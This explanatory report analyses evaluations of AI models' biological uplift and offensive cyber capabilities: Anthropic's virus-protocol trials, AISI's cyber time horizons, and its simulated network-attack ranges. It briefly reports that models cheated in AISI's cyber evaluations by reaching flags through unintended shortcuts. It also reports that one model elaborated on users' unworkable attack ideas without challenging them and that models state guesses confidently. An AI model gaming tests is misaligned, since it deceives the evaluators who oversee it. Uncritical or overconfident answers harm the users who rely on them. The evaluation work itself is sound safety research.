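For the three 2025 models, the score without the model is the published average divided by the published ratio. The ratios for the two 2026 models are calculated from the scores.

The last two rows are the fairest to compare. The groups that used Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (a model Anthropic did not release to the public) both had three days, and Anthropic graded them alongside the same six-person control group. The average score rose from 0.52 with Opus 4.6 to 0.64 with Mythos Preview, and critical failures fell from 6.6 to 4.3. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than the control group's, but only better on average than those written with Opus 4.6.

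Comparisons with Opus 4.5 are less reliable. Its groups had four days, although Anthropic later said that everyone in the Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview trials had the same 16 hours of working time. Anthropic also changed the published results for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 card lowered the average score from 0.668 to 0.61 and critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining either change. A lower score alongside fewer critical failures suggests that the plans were marked again or that some were left out.

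On either version, biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. This is surprising, because Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the Virology Capabilities Test (48.3% against 47.7%) and passed the lower limit on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks, while Opus 4.5 had passed three. With ten people in each group, chance is a plausible explanation, as is the tighter schedule, which left less time to reflect between sessions. In a separate Anthropic trial, 20 molecular biologists had up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological workflows. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those without it, and there was no significant difference between the two models. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was a step backwards, or whether the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was steady.

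The novice trial isn't comparable with the expert trials. Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.53 with novices and 1.82 with biologists, but the two groups wrote different plans and Deloitte marked them on different rubrics, so the ratios don't show which group gained more from the model.

### A ratio that falls while plans improve

Biologists using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, and biologists using the newer Mythos Preview scored 1.73 times as high as theirs. But the protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.8 for those written with Opus 4.5.

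The ratio of the model group's average score to the control group's fell from 1.97 for Opus 4.5 to 1.73 for Mythos Preview. About two-thirds of the fall comes from the stronger control group, which averaged about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.37 in the later one. If it had stayed at 0.34, the ratio for Mythos Preview would have been 1.89. The rest comes from the slightly lower average with the model, 0.64 compared with 0.668, which may only reflect differences in marking, since Anthropic's revised average for Opus 4.5 was 0.61.

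The later control group had six people, so one or two able participants could explain its higher score. Ordinary search has also improved, and Anthropic has not said whether control participants could see AI summaries in their search results. Anthropic's stated standard is uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but a control group recruited in 2026 presumably used the 2026 internet. If the newer internet is more helpful, the trial understates uplift by that standard.

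Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal, and Opus 4.5 fell just short of that. If one of the 11 control participants had scored about 0.06 lower, the ratio would have reached 2. Against the control group from the Opus 4 trial, which averaged 0.27, the ratio would have been about 2.4. Anthropic was right not to use that group, because its members had two days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. But a result this sensitive to chance and the choice of control group cannot support a yes-or-no decision.

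The control score of 0.37 is uncertain. For the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic gave the critical failures in the text of the card but the average scores only in a chart, and readers have taken different values from it. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group. The chart covers two internet-only groups, one from the Opus 4.5 trial and one from 2026, so 0.27 may be the older group's score after re-marking. If it were the newer group's score, the ratio for Mythos Preview would be about 2.4, an increase since Opus 4.5.

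### Counting critical failures

The number of critical failures is a better measure of the plans because it doesn't depend on a control group. The average fell from 9.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.3 with Mythos Preview 14 months later. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives 11.6 for the internet-only group in 2026, a figure Anthropic did not print in its text.

One critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, though, so the average can fall a long way before anyone writes a working protocol. If a writer had the same chance of getting each of the 18 points right, and the points were independent, an average of 9.6 failures would mean roughly one complete protocol in a million, 4.3 would mean about one in 140, and 1.8 would mean about one in seven. Real mistakes are not independent, and some points are harder than others, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they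 show how a steady fall in errors could suddenly start to produce working protocols.

The choice of threshold can change how a trial's result is interpreted. In November 2025, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. In February 2026, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better represented the obstacles people face when they try to carry out a protocol. Opus 4.6 users averaged 6.6 critical failures, above both thresholds. Two months later, Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but did not meet the new one.

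Anthropic changed the threshold before it published any result that would have crossed the old one, and it had already described its original limits as highly conservative. The illustration partly supports the change, since an average of 4.5 failures corresponds to fewer than one complete protocol in 170. Still, readers who tracked only whether each model passed would have missed the largest improvement of 2026.

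The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6. All but two of the protocols had at least four critical failures. An attacker needs only one good plan, so the best result matters as well as the average. But the attacker would also have to know which plan was best and where its remaining errors were.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol without a biologist, in five runs with extra tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by biologists using the same model. On average, then, sixteen hours of work by someone with a doctorate did not measurably improve the protocol. As in Scale AI's trial with novices, much of the measured uplift comes from the model's own answers.

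### What replaced the protocol trial

The human trials Anthropic listed for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September did not include the virus protocol. Anthropic already treated these models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applied safeguards accordingly, so another trial on a known virus was unlikely to change its decision. Dropping the trial made sense because Anthropic had shifted its focus to novel weapons, but it ended the only series that tested several generations of models on roughly the same task.

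| Date and model | Participants | Comparison group | Marked on | Result | Critical errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Opus 4 | Novices, groups of 8–10 | Internet only | Deloitte's rubric for acquiring a weapon | 63% against 25% | Some in every plan |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 20 molecular biologists | Internet only | Expert grading of novel workflows | About twice the control score | No plan broadly judged likely to succeed |
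| April 2026, Mythos Preview | 10 biologists | None described | Expert grading of a catastrophic scenario | In line with earlier models | Gaps in even the best plans |
| June 2026, Mythos 5 | Five teams of three | None described | Uplift scale | Teams reported moderate to high uplift | Critical gaps in every plan |
| June 2026, Mythos 5 | 10 chemists | 3 of the 10, internet only | Uplift scale | Moderate uplift, no scores given | Unsolved physical and scaling problems |
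| June 2026, Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each with an AI specialist | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Quality and feasibility of a crop-protection plan | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialists | Not given |
| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Five biologists, each with an AI specialist | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | The same crop-protection task | Specialists marginally ahead | Not given |

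No control group is described for the trials with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on catastrophic scenarios, which relied on graders or participants to judge how much the model had helped. The graders for Mythos Preview found no plan that was both substantially improved by the model and credible enough to carry out. They also noticed that the model elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without challenging them.

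The chemists' exercise had a control group of three people. Anthropic wrote that the model gave "significant uplift" over that group but published no scores. With seven people using the model and three in the control group, a standard rank test could reach statistical significance only if almost all of the seven outscored all three controls. That may have happened, or Anthropic may have used "significant" in its everyday sense.

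The crop-protection exercise tested whether specialist knowledge still matters once everyone has the model. Teams of two had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams, and Anthropic called this its strongest piece of evidence that the model could stand in for scarce experts. If specialists and generalists were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the generalists would occur by chance one time in five. Such a result would be much rarer if specialists kept a large advantage, so it is moderate evidence that they did not.

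In the repeat with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that specialists instead scored marginally higher. It also reported that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and that the strongest generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. The two exercises suggest that any remaining advantage for specialists on this task is small, but with 11 teams in all, a moderate advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

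Graders of the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Nobody attempted the task without the model, so the thirtyfold speed-up this estimate might suggest was not measured. Seven of the nine participants who rated the Mythos 5.1 exercise judged that it would have been impossible without the model, but they had just completed it with the model's help.

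Expert ratings are the only human measure that continued after the protocol trial ended. Specialists tried to plan an attack with a model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Mythos Preview received a median of 2, the rating for useful information that saves an expert meaningful time. Biologists also gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, and one chemist gave it a 0. At that point, no expert had given any of the models a 4.

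A flat median is weak evidence that progress stopped, because the scale has only five levels and experts may raise their standard for a crucial insight as models improve. The experts' and teams' descriptions are more informative. They repeatedly found that the models over-engineered their designs, stated guesses with confidence and rarely produced a new idea. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. If that pattern is real, uplift will stay larger for people who already have expertise, even after a model's average plan matches theirs.

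Anthropic has also said that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it wrote that the model did not advance the company's frontier. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, it wrote that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The gaps in the record of human trials are therefore partly a result of policy, and they occur where Anthropic expects the smallest gains.

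### Other developers

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed one biological trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It omitted OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, which as of mid-2026 was still the only human planning trial with numerical results that any of these companies besides Anthropic was known to have published. Meta reportedly ran a trial with novices for its Llama 4 models but did not release the results.

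Google DeepMind has tested its models for biological risk but discloses much less than Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief safety overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which mentioned tests without giving their results, with Anthropic's 150 pages. He complained that Anthropic also withheld some results. Developers therefore can't be compared on human uplift. A company that has published no trial may not have run one, or it may have run one and found either no uplift or something worrying.

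### The limits of marking one's own model

Anthropic chose the tasks, hired the participants, set the pass marks and decided what to publish. Deloitte's marking gives some independence, but Deloitte was working for Anthropic. Anthropic has not said whether Deloitte's markers knew which participants had used Claude, whereas OpenAI's grader in 2024 did not know who had access to GPT-4. Hiding this from markers would be difficult, since text copied from a model is often recognisable.

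Outsiders also cannot check the rubrics, which are kept secret for good reason, since a detailed list of the mistakes that ruin a virus protocol would help an attacker. Anthropic shares its complete assessments with its outside testing partners. It could publish each participant's total score and number of critical failures without revealing any biology. That would clear up the confusion over the 0.37 and show how much of each average came from one or two people.

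The trials also used earlier versions of the models, because human studies take too long to start only once the final version is ready. These earlier versions had their safeguards removed. For Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on automated tests to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the final one. It did not compare the two versions of Mythos 5 directly.

The main problem is that small groups, shifting conditions and discretion over which trials to run leave too much to Anthropic's judgement, even when that judgement is good. None of this shows that Anthropic skewed its results to make its models look safe. It applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4, against its commercial interest, even though the measured uplift was below its own limit.

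In September 2026, an outside review by MCNAIR, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encouraged Anthropic to scale up its human-run evaluations, develop new tests with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments. Reviving the virus protocol would be an easy first step, because the task and rubric already exist and each group needs only 16 hours. Anthropic could compare groups using Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.1 with a larger internet-only group, and have markers grade the work without knowing which group produced it. This would show how much of the change since 2025 came from the models.

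## Cyber tasks in isolation and the lengthening time horizon

Cyber tests are easier to repeat than biological uplift trials because testers can give every new model the same tasks and have a program check the results. AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, which is long enough to fit trend lines.

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. A model gets access to a small system with a deliberate weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A program checks the flag, so nobody has to judge the answer. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code), but a real attack requires many such steps in sequence.

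### AISI's narrow suite

AISI's collection of isolated tasks, the narrow cyber suite, contained 96 by mid-2026. AISI uses a subset of 70 to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
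| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The labels are rough. In its 2025 trends report, AISI equated apprentice level with less than a year's experience.

The best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

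These numbers come from tests with different token budgets. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the budget caps how many tokens a model may process in one attempt. AISI capped attempts at the easier two levels at 2.5 million tokens, but allowed 50 million for the practitioner and expert tasks on its latest chart. The chart offers a fair comparison among the models it includes, but all of them were released since August 2025, so it doesn't show how an older model would have done on expert tasks with the same budget.

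An average success rate also does not show how successes are spread across tasks. A model that averages 50% might solve every task half the time, so an attacker who tried a task five times would succeed 97% of the time. Or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, so repeated attempts would not help.

According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outperformed Mythos Preview on a range of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks within weeks. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the first.

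### How testers estimate a time horizon

Success rates at a fixed difficulty level eventually hit a ceiling. METR addressed this problem for software engineering with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI and others have applied this four-step method to cyber tasks.

1. Testers assign each task a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
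2. The model attempts every task several times, and testers record how often it succeeds.
3. Analysts fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. They usually choose a logistic curve, on which every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.
4. They find the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. AISI's recent estimates use 80%.

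*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critique of METR's statistics, explains the method as a form of item-response theory, which is also used to analyze school and university exams. Exam analysts have to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students from the answers. METR uses the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty, so it measures a model's ability in minutes or hours.

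Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 64 minutes, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 8 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 2 | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 0.5 | 33% |

This model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Both numbers describe the same performance, so comparing horizons from different studies requires checking the success rate each one uses. The slope in this example is invented, but 16 minutes is AISI's actual 80% estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. It means that the model would succeed at four in five tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. It is not a limit on how long the model can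 work.

AISI put the 80% horizon of the best models at about 2 hours by mid-2026, under the same token cap. That is 7.5 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or 2.9 doublings. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and the strongest models in AISI's data came out seven months later, in April 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 2.4 months. This estimate is too short because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking when it came out. AISI instead fits an exponential curve through all the models that were the most capable of their time.

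### From 8 months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI first estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. In the chart it published that December for 50% success, models went from managing tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 to tasks of more than an hour in mid-2025. AISI called 8 months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter.

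In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold if it doubles every 8 months.

Some of the difference between the two estimates comes from their starting dates. The second starts almost two years later than the published chart, so it leaves out the slower early period. Cyber progress probably did accelerate, as AISI says, but much of the change may have happened around the end of 2024 rather than in the three months between the estimates.

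AISI published the February figure in May 2026 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, adding that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. It said it was unclear whether the two models' results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. By late November 2026, AISI had published no newer estimate of the doubling time for its full record.

Time horizons in software engineering have grown at a similar rate. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. This supports the cyber trend because METR uses different tasks, although the two organisations tested many of the same models with much the same method.

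### What the token cap does

AISI describes the 2.5-million-token cap as low. It kept the cap so that new and old models would be tested under the same conditions, and because the newest models succeed too often without it for a time horizon to be calculated.

The token cap matters most for long tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the length of tasks with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve them. Tasks that take a person a minute take a model thousands of tokens, and tasks that take a person an hour take millions. A model with a fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and the attempt counts as a failure even if the model had the skill to finish.

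When AISI raised the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the previous year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. If the 4.7-month doubling trend steepened by the same proportion, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, but this is only a rough estimate because the two trends cover different periods.

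The 14-hour figure also warrants caution because it extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes a person 12 hours.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used seven benchmarks from different fields, including 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt. It concluded that testers should report performance across a range of token budgets and compare model generations at equal budgets. Results at small budgets indicate what attackers with little money could do, and results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do. On this view, no single doubling time is correct, and AISI's figure of 4.7 months describes models working with a small token budget.

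A fixed cap also favors systems that use fewer tokens. In an earlier experiment, AISI improved the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The new version needed only about 13% as many tokens as the old one to reach a 25% success rate. Better scaffolds can therefore lengthen a horizon without any change in the model, which makes it harder to attribute a trend to the models alone.

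### Long tasks and human times

Estimates for the newest models depend on only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Within the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Because neither model regularly fails these tasks, the suite can't show how long tasks must be before the models' success rates start to fall. AISI reports very wide upper margins of error for both.

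The best models' horizon under the cap is surprisingly short, at about two hours. AISI doesn't tie that figure to a particular model. A fitted curve can give a horizon this short when a model fails some tasks that people finish quickly, and AISI says that models do struggle with some of these. It also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Because performance is uneven, a model with a two-hour horizon may still reliably complete a particular eight-hour task.

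Errors in the human times matter less if they are consistent. If experts had guessed twice the true time for every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious because the newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks. If experts overestimated those alone, the newest models would appear to have improved faster than they did. AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, so its estimates are weakest there.

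AISI also had few models to work with, especially for the early years. To test the effect, it recalculated the pre-Mythos Preview trend leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year, so no single model is responsible for the trend. But this range is much narrower than the real uncertainty because it ignores the token cap, the choice of tasks and mistakes in the human times.

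Undetected cheating can also make a score overstate a model's skill, for example when the model finds a flag by a shortcut that the task's writers didn't intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### Other published horizons

Independent researchers have found similar doubling times but very different horizons. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks with tasks that would take experts from half a second to 25 hours. He found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months and was 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

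An estimate from a live contest was ten times longer. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an AI track that its researchers ran in March 2025 at a hacking competition with more than 8,000 human teams. It reports that AI could solve half of the challenges that took a median participant about an hour. A median participant is probably slower than the experts in Peters's estimates, and using slower people's times lengthens the model's measured horizon.

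Peters attempted each task only once, relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks take humans, and had only capture-the-flag competitions as a source of longer tasks. He later agreed with a commenter that his time estimates could be a significant reason his horizons were so much lower than METR's. In November 2025, he announced an extension with more benchmarks, repeated attempts and time estimates from a security professional.

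A study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research closely matches that plan. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with 2 million tokens, and a larger budget raised the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) adds in his newsletter, *Import AI 452*, that the researchers used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and that ten professionals calibrated the times.

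| Source | Models up to | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* | March 2025 | About 1 hour | Not estimated |
| Peters | Mid-2025 | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, first estimate | Mid-2025 | Over 1 hour | 8 months |
| Lyptus Research | February 2026 | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

The time horizon estimates of six minutes in mid-2025 and three hours in February 2026 can't both be right on the same scale. They imply a thirtyfold increase in about eight months, whereas doubling every 5.7 months would give less than a threefold increase. Most of the difference must come from the method. The doubling times are more consistent, as one would expect if each study's timing errors were roughly constant across its tasks. The finding that the horizon doubles in about five months at modest token budgets is therefore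 more reliable than any claim that models can now do tasks of a particular length.

### Cybench and its successors

Developers and researchers also use public benchmarks that report a plain success rate. Cybench, one of the best known, has 40 professional-level tasks from four hacking competitions. *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of Anthropic's subset of these tasks on the first attempt. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the maximum score, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

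OpenAI's results rose quickly in the same period. On CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit known weaknesses in web applications, the score rose from 40% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 80% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks, the score rose from 27% to 76%. OpenAI generally counts one of those tasks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 72% chance of passing. OpenAI's scores are therefore not comparable with AISI's averages, although the rise between the two models is still informative.

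As models approached the maximum scores on older benchmarks, researchers built harder ones. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn each of 898 real software vulnerabilities into working control of the program. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index, on which Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The index includes AISI's suite, so it only partly corroborates AISI's finding. It mostly measures how well models exploit known weaknesses. An attacker would also have to find weaknesses in source code, and Epoch AI found no benchmark for that skill that still had room for higher scores.

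### How far behind open-weight models are

The most capable models have always been closed, meaning only their developers hold the weights. Defenders can use the time before an open-weight model catches up to prepare for similar abilities being available without dependable safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On the 70-task subset, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated network attack, on which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only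 a few such simulations. Lyptus Research, quoted by Clark, estimated that an earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind.

If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means open models can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best closed models can. Open models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker running the model on other hardware might pay more or less.

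GLM-5.2 was four months behind because it matched models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well ahead of those models when it was released. The gap in ability can therefore widen even as the lag in months shrinks. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag held, an open model would match the April models between August and November 2026. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to publish the weights, still trailed the leading American closed models.

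## Simulated network attacks from start to finish

A real intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network, break into one computer, use it to reach the next, and keep track of it all for hours or days. Isolated hacking tasks don't require all of this, so AISI tests whether models can do it in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Most of its published results come from three of them.

### The three ranges

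"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI planted a chain of weaknesses in it and divided the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. A model starts with access to the network, as if someone had already broken in. AISI's paper on its first two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated that the attack would take a human expert 14 hours. AISI has since raised its estimate to 20 hours.

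"Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which uses computers to run physical machinery. Neither range has security software or anyone defending it, and neither penalizes a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

AISI made "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far, much more like a well-run company's network, and reported the first results on 1 December 2026. It simulates a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate network sections for office work, system management and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the range's protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches for attacks on individual machines. AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK government's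 National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design.

AISI built a solution into "The Last Ones" but planted no route to the goal in "Zero Energy", where a model could succeed only by finding weaknesses that the designers had left by accident. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another summary, that the NCSC reviewed the design of "Zero Energy" without finding a complete route.

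### Average steps on "The Last Ones"

AISI counts the steps a model completes before it stops, so it could track progress on "The Last Ones" long before any model finished. Its paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, averaged 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before at the same token budget.

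Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also increased the average number of steps by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, a 59% gain would lift the average from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI later reported at 100 million tokens. On those figures, a tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps, and a doubling added a little under two.

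This kind of improvement takes money but no technical skill. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the extra six steps cost less than $80. But if Opus 4.6 had kept gaining six steps for every tenfold increase in tokens, far beyond the budgets AISI tested, it would have needed tens of billions of tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. That would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

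Newer models make better use of extra tokens, as they do on the isolated tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used, on which GPT-4o levels off early while the newest models keep climbing steeply past a million tokens. A weak model that can't get past a step probably spends its remaining tokens failing at it. The gap between old and new models is therefore wider at large token budgets, so the rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps understates the improvement for an attacker who can afford more tokens.

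The steps also differ in length. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the expert's 14 hours, or less than half of the work. The last ten steps would therefore take an expert about 8 hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes each for the first 22.

Step counts also don't show why a model stops. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell whether such a model lacks the hacking skill for one particular step or the ability to follow a long plan. The difference matters for estimating danger, because a skilled person could help a model past one difficult step much more easily than they could fix a model that keeps losing track of its plan.

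DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. It cost an estimated $1.19 for 100 million tokens, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if they all stalled in the same place.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it soon after. In May, AISI reported results for the later version of Mythos Preview on both ranges.

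| Model | "The Last Ones", finished | "The Last Ones", average steps | "Cooling Tower", finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |

Progress looks abrupt when measured by complete attacks, partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. No model released before April 2026 had finished either range, and then models from two developers did so within weeks.

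The average number of steps also rose faster. The best average at 100 million tokens rose by about 0.8 steps a month between August 2024 and February 2026, assuming GPT-4o would have gained nothing from a larger budget, as its flat curve suggests. Between February and April 2026, it rose by about 3 steps a month. Two months is a short period for calculating a rate, but Mythos Preview was also well ahead of the trend on AISI's isolated tasks.

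Most of the rise from 16 to 22 steps came from the three attempts that finished. The ten attempts completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three successful attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. The comparison slightly favors Opus 4.6, because it excludes Mythos Preview's best attempts and none of Opus 4.6's. Still, it suggests that the range has a difficult stretch somewhere past the halfway point, and that a model that gets through it has a good chance of reaching the end.

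Ten attempts per model give only a rough estimate of each success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the earlier one, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in five.

The results on "Cooling Tower" are better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview had improved. The most recent models in AISI's paper averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the range, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the whole range in three attempts.

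AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability can happen without a new release, so a single early test of a model may become outdated if the developer keeps improving it. AISI had also warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the most capable models.

### Results on "Zero Energy"

AISI gave the models on "Zero Energy" a single goal, to obtain a stored credential for the main administrator account in the research section, and no hints about how to do it. The models could reach the network but had no login details.

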